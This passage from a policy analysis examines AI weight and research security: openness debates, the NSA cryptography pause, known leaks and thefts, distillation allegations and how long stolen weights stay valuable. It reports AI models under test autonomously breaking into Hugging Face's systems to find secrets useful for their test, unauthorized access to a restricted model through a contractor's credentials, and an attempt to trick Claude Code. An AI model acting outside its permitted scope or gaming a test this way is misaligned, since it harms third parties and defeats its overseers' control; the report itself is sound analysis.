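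A few people have combined the two arguments. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that Chinese labs were locking in gains from American models just as AI might begin to speed up its own development. Harjas's LessWrong post argued in the other direction, from the fear of China to a halt in frontier development. These writers treat the dangers as connected, as Anthropic does in its distillation statement. Most of the others used only the argument that suited them. Hawks asked for action against Chinese companies, while safety advocates asked for proof that the labs were keeping their promises.

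By framing weight security in two ways, the companies have therefore done more to give each camp its own reasons to support it than to bring the camps together. Where the camps do agree, they often want more than the companies offered. Toner asked Congress to push the labs to improve their cybersecurity and make clear that it was as important as rapid innovation. Mahmood, from the other camp, proposed Pentagon standards that would make improvement compulsory. Anthropic made no such request in its distillation statement, and labs could ignore the norms that OpenAI proposed.

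## The case for openness and against wider secrecy

Some people distrust the agreement on security, including developers of open-weight models, university researchers, civil libertarians, and people who fear that AI will concentrate power in a few companies or in the state. Few of them object to a company protecting its own weights, but they expect the secrecy to spread to methods and then to findings, until only a handful of companies and the officials who supervise them know what the best models can do. Everyone else would have to trust their claims, and mistakes that outsiders could have caught would go unnoticed.

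Critics of wider secrecy fear that researchers would publish fewer results, developers would never release the best models as open weights, outside evaluators and whistleblowers would see less, and people who defend computer systems would lack strong tools. These harms don't have to occur together, and some are easier to avoid than others.

### Keeping the best weights closed

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it, change it and study how it works internally, while a customer of a closed model can only send it requests. Interpretability research usually needs the weights, so a university group can usually do it only on open-weight models. If the best models stay closed, their owners decide who studies how they work. Published weights also protect users from being cut off, because no company or government can withdraw a copy that someone already has.

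Keeping the best models' weights closed does limited harm to outside research for now, because open-weight models trail them by months rather than years. Outside researchers would still be the last to study a worrying behaviour that first appears in the most capable models. But a developer who publishes a model's weights and then discovers such a behaviour can't recall the copies.

### Defenders without strong tools

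In July 2026 an intruder got into part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that autonomous AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but the company didn't yet know whose model they ran on. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with weaker safeguards than usual. The models targeted Hugging Face's data to find secret information that would help them in the test.

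Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from an attack. Its staff first sent the material to leading models through commercial interfaces, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on their own servers. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the exposed credentials left the company.

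Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that defenders need tools close to the frontier "within hours or even minutes", without first applying to a vetting programme. Justin Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese models would have taken away the tool that an American company used to defend itself against another American company's models. He accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors and that they undercut American competitors, but he wants US officials to check whether American models help defenders before restricting the alternatives.

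The incident is good evidence that organisations should have a capable model they can run themselves, but weaker evidence for publishing the best models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job. The hosted American models failed because of their filters, and a provider could exempt known defenders from those filters in advance. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not "an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

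Loosening the filters has drawbacks too. Washington considered limiting foreign access to two of Anthropic's models but dropped the idea after the company added safeguards, according to Claims Journal. OpenAI has tried giving selected people more access. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced the coming release of Astra, it said it would at first limit the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. That helps an organisation that is already approved, but one that applies in the middle of an attack is in the position Wolf described. Even a trusted tester may have to send logs and passwords to another company.

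Open weights don't automatically help small organisations. A commenter under Hugging Face's post asked whether a victim without expensive servers could do the same analysis with a much smaller model. Another replied that four desktop-sized Nvidia machines could run GLM-5.2, a setup that is cheap for a company but not for a school or a small clinic.

Attackers can download the same model, and nobody can then cut off their access. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some hawks would also object to getting help from Z.AI, one of the companies that American agencies accused of distillation in September.

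### Fewer published results: the cryptography dispute

Cryptographers come to trust an encryption method after many people have publicly tried and failed to break it. Anthropic followed this custom in July 2026 when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described two attacks its researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital-signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

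In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, the cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed the timing of AI's progress in finding cryptographic flaws. The world is replacing older public-key encryption with "post-quantum" methods, which quantum computers should not be able to break. If AI finds a flaw in one of these now, engineers can still choose another. On his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), Green noted that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code, while subtler results often still need human experts to check them. If a lab keeps such a result secret, fewer experts can check it.

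By December, Anthropic was withholding some of its findings. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect the new American post-quantum standards. They had told the US government and were consulting it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Anthropic had, however, published other results on post-quantum encryption on November 30.

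The government may want much more. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering security clearances for AI industry workers doing sensitive cryptographic work, limits on what commercial users can do, and a right to see significant code-breaking findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would become formal rules or who would enforce them. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

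*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the labs had told officials they hadn't broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. The labs are responsible for their own security, so weak security became one argument for stopping research. This gives supporters of openness their own reason to want well-guarded labs.

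Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts part of the government's position. Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomes cooperation between labs, security agencies and cryptographers, and thinks discoverers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, but she objects to slowing discovery itself. She argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs, and that cryptography is strong because researchers have attacked it openly for decades. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field.

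Others object to the NSA's plans more strongly. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert who used to work for the American Civil Liberties Union, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Daniel Castro warned in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026) that limits on finding flaws could leave Americans more exposed to attack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disagreed, saying on a podcast that code-breaking was a special case and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

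Goldwasser's distinction between delaying publication and stopping research seems right to me. A delay gives people time to replace the weak encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own replacement from several years away to the first half of 2027. A pause in research leaves the flaws in place for anyone who keeps looking. Good security can protect model weights for as long as they matter, because nobody can work out a model's exact numbers by reasoning, but a mathematical weakness stays secret only until someone else finds it.

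One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If so, a Chinese model could find by January a weakness that an American model could find in October, before most companies have replaced anything. The real delay could be longer, because such a search takes a lot of computing power. Officials who want a pause are right to take theft seriously, since stealing an attack may be much quicker than rediscovering it. But that is a reason to secure the findings, and a pause goes further than that.

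### Less scrutiny from outside

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The administration has not explained publicly why it keeps this review quiet. VandeHei compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", although he approved of the cooperation overall and noted that no other federal agency has the staff and skill for the job. The arrangement is close to what people who fear concentrated state power warned about, because an agency that breaks codes would help decide what everyone else may learn about breaking them. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Soghoian told Reuters outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the NSA.

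Companies can hide security incidents too. Hugging Face could describe the July attack in detail but couldn't name the attacker, and the public learned the cause because OpenAI chose to announce it. In August, OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the attack by calling for mandatory safety testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. His proposal wouldn't weaken weight security, because a company can report that its model escaped a test without revealing anything a thief could use.

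Whistleblowers face a more direct conflict with security. RAND's study of algorithmic insights includes reporting channels and protections for whistleblowers starting at its second insight level, and higher levels add software that flags unusual behaviour. This software may flag an employee who gathers documents for a regulator just as it would one who gathers them for a rival company. Formal protections therefore do little unless staff can report to someone outside the security team, and preferably outside the company.

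### Guarding a file without hiding research

Supporters of weight security can reply that a company can protect its model weights and still publish its research. Helen Toner's testimony to the Senate supports this view, as do the RAND scales, which let a company set a lower security level for its insights than for its weights. The measures added at ISL2 are mostly cheap. Outside evaluators could still test the model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it, though such an interface would rule out much of the research on the model's internals.

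The reply is persuasive if a company wants to protect only its weights, but less so if it also wants to protect its insights, as both camps generally recommend. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that guarding insights restricts daily work more than guarding weights does. At ISL3, for example, a company labels and watermarks its documents, monitors what passes between teams, and controls copying and screenshots on researchers' computers. Defence contractors already follow similar rules. At ISL4, the company also reviews what staff publish, so they need a security office's approval to share their work.

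RAND has less evidence on how much research would suffer. Of the 20 specialists in its workshop, only one was there for expertise in AI research and one for AI safety. Most of the others worked in security, and people who design restrictions may underestimate how much they hinder the people who work under them. RAND leaves each organisation to judge whether the protection is worth the harm to research.

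The cryptography findings fall outside both scales. They are neither weights nor algorithmic insights, since they don't make AI systems better. A company could follow RAND's advice exactly and still face a demand to hide what its model discovered. Blaming weight security for this would be unfair, because the US government tried and failed to restrict encryption in the 1990s, long before people worried about stolen models. But the critics are right that a promise to keep only the weights secret doesn't limit what officials may ask for next.

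### How much openness each camp would give up

Among the hawks, Arnold would give up the most openness, because his plan makes the riskiest models and the methods behind them state secrets. Developers of low-risk models would disclose just enough for civil society to monitor them. One of his tests for high risk is whether a model keeps its goals when someone tries to change them. Safety researchers would want to study such a model, but most of them couldn't under his plan. He would put independent computer scientists on the task force that defines the risk levels, but he doesn't explain how outsiders would check the secret work afterwards.

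Leopold Aschenbrenner would also keep research on new methods secret. Other hawks want more to be published, at least model weights, as the House Homeland Security Committee's call for an American alternative shows.

Hawks split over open weights because they disagree about what it means to win the contest with China. Some want the world to build on American models, so they favor publishing weights to attract users who would otherwise choose Qwen or DeepSeek. Others want the United States to have the most capable models, and they object that publishing the best weights gives China what its spies would otherwise have to steal. A country can pursue both aims by publishing good models and keeping the best ones closed, as OpenAI does, but only while the published models are good enough to compete and the closed ones are clearly better.

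Safety advocates tend to want secrecy only for what is dangerous. Toner would keep training methods secret but not test results. Jeffrey Ladish wants dangerous models locked up, but not by unaccountable officials. The outside audits that AI Lab Watch wants would require sharing some secrets with more people.

Buck Shlegeris's distinction between misuse by outsiders and misuse by people inside an AI company helps explain why safety advocates disagree about open weights. Publishing weights makes misuse by outsiders easier, but it also makes it harder for insiders to keep a powerful model to themselves. Advocates who mainly fear engineered diseases, or who want governments to be able to pause AI development, will oppose publishing dangerous models, while those who mainly fear a takeover by a company or a government have more reason to accept the risk. Even after publication, insiders keep an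 advantage because they have far more chips to run the model on.

### What evidence would settle it

The cryptography dispute could provide an early test. When the government and the companies release the withheld weaknesses, cryptographers can check whether anyone else found them in the meantime. If a university or a Chinese lab publishes the same results before mid-2027, Goldwasser and Soghoian will look right about containment. If nobody does, the case for secrecy will be stronger but not proven, because a foreign intelligence service that found the weaknesses would also keep quiet.

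The argument about defenders needs evidence from more than one incident. Companies that suffer attacks could record which models the attackers used, which tools the defenders asked for and how long it took to get access. If approved defenders regularly got help from hosted models within an hour or two, Wolf's case for open weights would be much weaker. If attackers turned out to depend heavily on open-weight models, the case for keeping strong models closed would be stronger, even if defenders used open-weight models too.

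Outside scrutiny is best judged by what reviewers find when they see the full record. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers in some cases, and if they keep finding nothing important in the redacted passages, the company will have earned some trust in its redactions. The government could offer a similar check on itself by publishing how many models it has held back and the general reason for each.

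## What has been stolen, leaked or copied so far

A handful of serious losses from AI companies are publicly known, and careless or opportunistic people caused most of them. There is no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model by a foreign intelligence service, the attacker that worries both camps most. The known losses include model weights, research know-how, access to a restricted model, and model answers that make distillation possible.

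### Weights

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and a year later nobody had publicly confirmed one at a frontier developer. The closest cases since then are two break-ins at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers.

On October 6, 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. Three days later, it said in its first public notice that it had found no sign that the intruder had reached customers' model data, according to 杨's Chinese-language *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026). On October 23, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and a day later they used that access to run their own job on the machines. On November 9, Fireworks updated its notice to say that the early October breach had affected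 "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of accounts, as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported. In 杨's account, the incomplete models were unfinished weights.

These were customers' half-trained models, and one customer, the software company Notion, used Fireworks to run open-weight models that anyone could download. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), the attackers in early October were a well-known criminal group. Fireworks connected the breaches to "LLMJacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. Google's investigators have seen this cost a victim more than $100,000 in a day. A gang that resells access has little use for unfinished weights and may have come across them by chance.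 The case shows that an ordinary gang can reach weights on a commercial platform, and that a company's first account of a breach can miss this.

Two older leaks involved models that their developers had given to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's successor that July. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models. Nobody broke in to get either file, and neither model was the best available at the time.

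### Know-how

The best-documented loss of know-how is Linwei Ding's theft from Google. Ding joined the company in 2019 and began copying confidential files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was recruiting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted material into a notes app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The pages described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, including chip designs meant to reduce the company's dependence on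 Nvidia.

In 2023 Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Business Today (2026) reported that, according to prosecutors, the company's documents showed plans to replicate Google's computing platform and upgrade it for China's needs. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, ruling that there was too little evidence that Ding intended his conduct to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced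 to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related funds and companies.

A court ruling now counts against China hawks who cite Ding as an example of Chinese state espionage. He did apply to a talent programme run by Shanghai's city government, promising to help China build internationally competitive computing power, but only at the end of 2023, months after most of the copying. The ruling weakens the case as evidence of what Beijing orders, but much less as evidence of what Beijing might gain, because a government can benefit from a theft it never asked for.

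In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of its AI technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reported that the hacker was not believed to have reached training data, algorithms or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners and appeared to be an individual with no government ties. The New York Times made the breach public in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, argued that a state could have broken in just as easily. He was right about the weakness, though that doesn't show that any state exploited it.

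Rival labs have also accused each other. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. It sued OpenAI a month later. OpenAI said it had no interest in other labs' secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because it described the conduct of departing employees but no misconduct by OpenAI itself. The judge allowed xAI to amend it. The dispute is relevant to weight security mainly as a reminder that people who change jobs carry know-how between American companies as well as abroad.

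### Access to a restricted model

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Members of a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group found the model's location online using details from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI. They were still using the model regularly when Bloomberg reported the story two weeks later.

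Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems or affected its own. Bloomberg's source said that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, and that it had avoided hacking tasks, reportedly to avoid attracting attention. The group did not need the weights, and Anthropic could still cut off its access. The intruders apparently meant no harm, but that was luck, and a thief who wanted the model's hacking skill for a few weeks would have found this access nearly as useful as a stolen copy.

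That spring Anthropic also exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, through a mistake in packaging a software release. The code contained no weights, but it showed competitors how Anthropic builds a product around its models.

### Distillation and the September advisory

The largest recorded losses by volume are the model outputs that Chinese companies have allegedly collected for distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory of September 8, 2026 accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and four other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges. The companies allegedly used the model makers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide their customers' identities, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among teams of developers.

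The agencies say that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the data DeepSeek distilled.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. Its list of American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 that January. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, or may have merged lists from different periods. These inconsistencies don't refute the general accusation, which fits what Anthropic and OpenAI had already told the government, but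 they are a reason not to rely on the advisory's claims about which American model was used to train which DeepSeek model.

The volume is also hard to interpret. Billions of tokens over millions of exchanges averages roughly a thousand tokens each. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion distilled tokens would be less than 1 percent of that. But the later training stages, which teach a model to reason and use tools, need far less data, and a few billion well-chosen tokens could supply much of it. A token count therefore can't show whether distillation is the core of the companies' development.

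The agencies write that the extraction took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a probability of about 55 to 80 percent, and awareness is a much weaker claim than direction or support. In the advisory's summary, the agencies accuse the companies of breaking terms of use and evading safeguards, but not of stealing weights.

China's government answered the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's AI progress to self-reliance, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless but defended distillation as a common way for AI models to learn from each other, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also said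 that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The two answers are hard to reconcile, since a company that learns from American models is not being self-reliant. Neither ministry addressed the claims about individual companies, and Stan knew of no public rebuttal from any of the six by September 10.

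The commerce ministry has a point about common practice, but the comparison is incomplete because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models for others to use, while the American developers' terms forbid using their models' answers to build competitors.

### What better security would have stopped

RAND's levels for weights (SL) and insights (ISL) give a rough way to judge which losses were preventable.

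| Case | How it happened | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Meta sent the file to outside researchers | SL3, which lets only a few people copy weights, but it would have ended the research release too |
| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's employee leaked the file | SL3, by giving the customer an interface instead of the file |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Stolen credentials, then an attack on a cloud provider | SL3 for the credentials; SL4 for the provider, since it keeps weights in dedicated installations |
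| Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | An employee copied documents | ISL3, which controls copying on staff computers; weight security is irrelevant |
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | A hacker read staff discussions | ISL2 or ISL3, by limiting who sees sensitive research, though the hacker might still have read something |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | A contractor's credentials | No weight security; stricter logins and vetting for contractors |
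| Claude Code, 2026 | A packaging mistake | No weight security; a check before release |
| Distillation, 2024–26 | Customer accounts and resellers | No weight security; account monitoring can only reduce it |

SL4 appears only once, for an attack through a supplier. None of the known thieves seems to have needed more skill or money than a criminal gang or an insider has, so the public record strongly supports reaching SL3 and guarding know-how to a similar standard. The case for SL4 and SL5 has to rest on other evidence, such as what intelligence services have done to other targets. The July attack on Hugging Face involved a different kind of intruder, an AI lab's own models.

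### Reading the silence

Detected cases are a biased sample, because clumsy thieves get caught more often. The August ruling described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official, told The Wire China that Ding had advertised Google's software in China and gone on "a marketing spree" for investors. Even so, Ding copied files for almost a year and kept his job for eight months after that. A trained spy who sought no investors might never have been noticed.

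Skilled state hackers can also go unnoticed at companies with large security teams. Microsoft disclosed that Russian state hackers entered its corporate email in late November 2023 and that it detected them on January 12, 2024. The hackers later accessed some of its source code. Intruders with seven weeks inside a lab that had no cap on outgoing data could copy a model many times over.

The absence of known thefts is not a sign that states are stealing weights successfully. Suppose someone initially assigns probability *p* to a state having stolen a frontier model's weights, and thinks such a theft would have become public with probability *q*. After hearing of no theft, their probability should be *p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*), which is never higher than *p*. If *p* is 50 percent and only one theft in ten would become public, the probability falls to 47 percent. If six in ten would become public,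 it falls to 29 percent.

If most top-level state attacks stay secret, as RAND's interviewees thought, the lower value of *q* is more realistic. A lack of reported thefts is then almost no evidence that none occurred, and people's beliefs about theft depend on their prior beliefs about motive and opportunity. The opportunity looks considerable, since Thiergart put most frontier labs well below SL5 in 2025. According to Andrew Lohn, the motive has grown only recently.

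The distillation campaigns are modest evidence against weight theft. A company with a stolen copy of Claude Fable 5 could generate as many training examples as its chips allowed, without needing fraudulent accounts, resellers or answers that the developer might have degraded on purpose. If the agencies are right about Moonshot AI, it probably didn't have the weights when it trained Kimi K3. This is much weaker evidence about China's intelligence services, which might keep a stolen model for hacking and never tell the country's AI companies about it.

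### What disclosure would settle

Developers could reduce this uncertainty without helping a thief. Each could confidentially report to a government agency every intrusion that reached a system holding frontier weights, how much data left, and how far back its logs go. The agency could publish yearly totals without naming companies. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights only if it leads to death or injury, so they might not have to report a quiet theft by a foreign state. A developer's statement that it has found no theft is weak evidence if its logs cover only a few weeks. Fireworks needed a month and outside investigators to establish what its intruders had reached.

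American intelligence agencies may learn of a theft by finding the stolen model in a foreign government's hands. They could tell Congress every year whether they have evidence of that, and publish a one-line answer if doing so would not expose a source. A yes would establish that a theft has happened, and a no, though weaker evidence, would still be much more informative than the present silence because the agencies would have looked.

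The dispute over distillation needs different records. The agencies could publish dated token counts for each company and correct or explain the list for DeepSeek. The six companies could let an independent auditor trace the sources of one disputed model's data. If most of the data for its later training stages came from American models, the agencies' claim about the core of Chinese development would be much stronger. If only a small share did, they would have to withdraw the claim.

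## How much a rival would gain from stolen weights

Anyone can download a strong AI model for free, and the alleged distillation campaigns suggest that companies can use customer accounts to copy much of what the best models add. Some people conclude that keeping the best models out of reach no longer matters much. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made a version of this argument in June about Anthropic's restricted hacking model. If the argument is right, developers and governments are preparing to spend heavily on guarding something that rivals will soon get anyway.

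A thief's gain depends on how much better the stolen model is than the best one the thief could get without stealing, and on how long the difference lasts.

### The measured gap

The most recent general estimate puts open-weight models about three months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newest closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

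Counted this way, the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, so a thief who copied Fable 5.1 on the day it came out would have had about two months before anyone could download a model with the same score. The gap on the day an open model is released has varied without an obvious trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

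The gap looks longer for hacking. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

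Part of the difference between three months and six or seven comes from timing. Z.ai said in mid-August that it would publish GLM-5.3's weights two weeks later. If it did, the gap on release day was between four and six months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares models by release date. It gives a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch's general index in May and gave an average gap of four months.

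It's unclear whether open models lag more in hacking than in other abilities. In July, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than it did overall. It rated the model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

### What the gap leaves out

All these figures compare open models with publicly available closed models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which a thief inside a lab could take. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, and open models match it two months after release, someone who steals it on the first day of internal use is five months ahead of open models.

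Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic withheld, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability when Anthropic announced it in April. Half a year later, no open-weight model had matched its 165 points on Epoch's index. Anthropic's own researchers think the gap closed sooner. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in September that similarly capable models had arrived, because Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could, like Mythos Preview, build complete attacks by itself. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but it doesn't obviously benefit from admitting that its own lead has shrunk.

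Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post covering 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. UK AISI also found that open models lagged further on long, multi-step tasks than on narrow ones. GLM-5.3, for example, beat Claude Fable 5 on CyberGym, a public test of finding known software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But when the security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, it completed only three of them even once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

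Distillation has a similar weakness. In an April memorandum, the White House wrote that models distilled without permission don't match the original's full performance, though they can look comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. Copying is still likely to be uneven, because a student model learns only from the answers its developer can collect. Short answers are cheap to collect by the million, but records of long tasks cost more and attract attention. The teacher may also refuse to demonstrate its most dangerous skills. Someone who steals the weights gets every skill the model has and can remove the refusals.

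### Why a stolen model loses value

A stolen model loses its advantage as other models catch up, unless the thief can improve it. By October, two closed models had passed Mythos Preview on Epoch's hacking index. Customers could then pay to use a model that was better at hacking than the one a thief might have stolen in April, though with filters and monitoring.

A cap on the data leaving a lab can make stolen weights nearly worthless even if it doesn't stop the theft, provided the theft takes longer than the rival needs to catch up. With a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, a compressed copy of a 2-terabyte model would take 125 days to leave the lab. If the theft started on the day of the model's release, a rival three months behind would have caught up before the copy was complete. A rival six or seven months behind would have two or three months to use it before catching up. Caps work less well for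 unreleased models, since the thief can start earlier.

Chips limit the gain too, but mostly for uses that need many copies of the model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That shortage would hinder a rival that wanted to run thousands of copies around the clock for AI research, but it would hardly affect a hacking unit. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

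In *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026), Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, says that China lacks the chips and data to develop a competitive frontier model. That shortage is a reason to worry less about China's own models, but it also makes American weights more attractive to steal.

### Weights now, insights later

A rival that steals weights gets one model, but stolen insights improve every model it later trains. RAND cites a halving time of eight months for the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, if a rival's methods are *g* months out of date, stealing the current ones multiplies the effect of its chips by roughly 2^(*g*/8). That is about 1.4 for a four-month lag and 2.8 for a one-year lag.

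A rival with a fifth of the leader's chips and year-old methods would have training runs worth about 7 percent of the leader's. Stealing the leader's methods would raise that to 20 percent. The gain would last only if the rival could then improve the methods as fast as the leader does. Otherwise it would fall behind again and have to keep stealing. The estimated gain is an upper limit, because the rival would already have the published part of the leader's progress.

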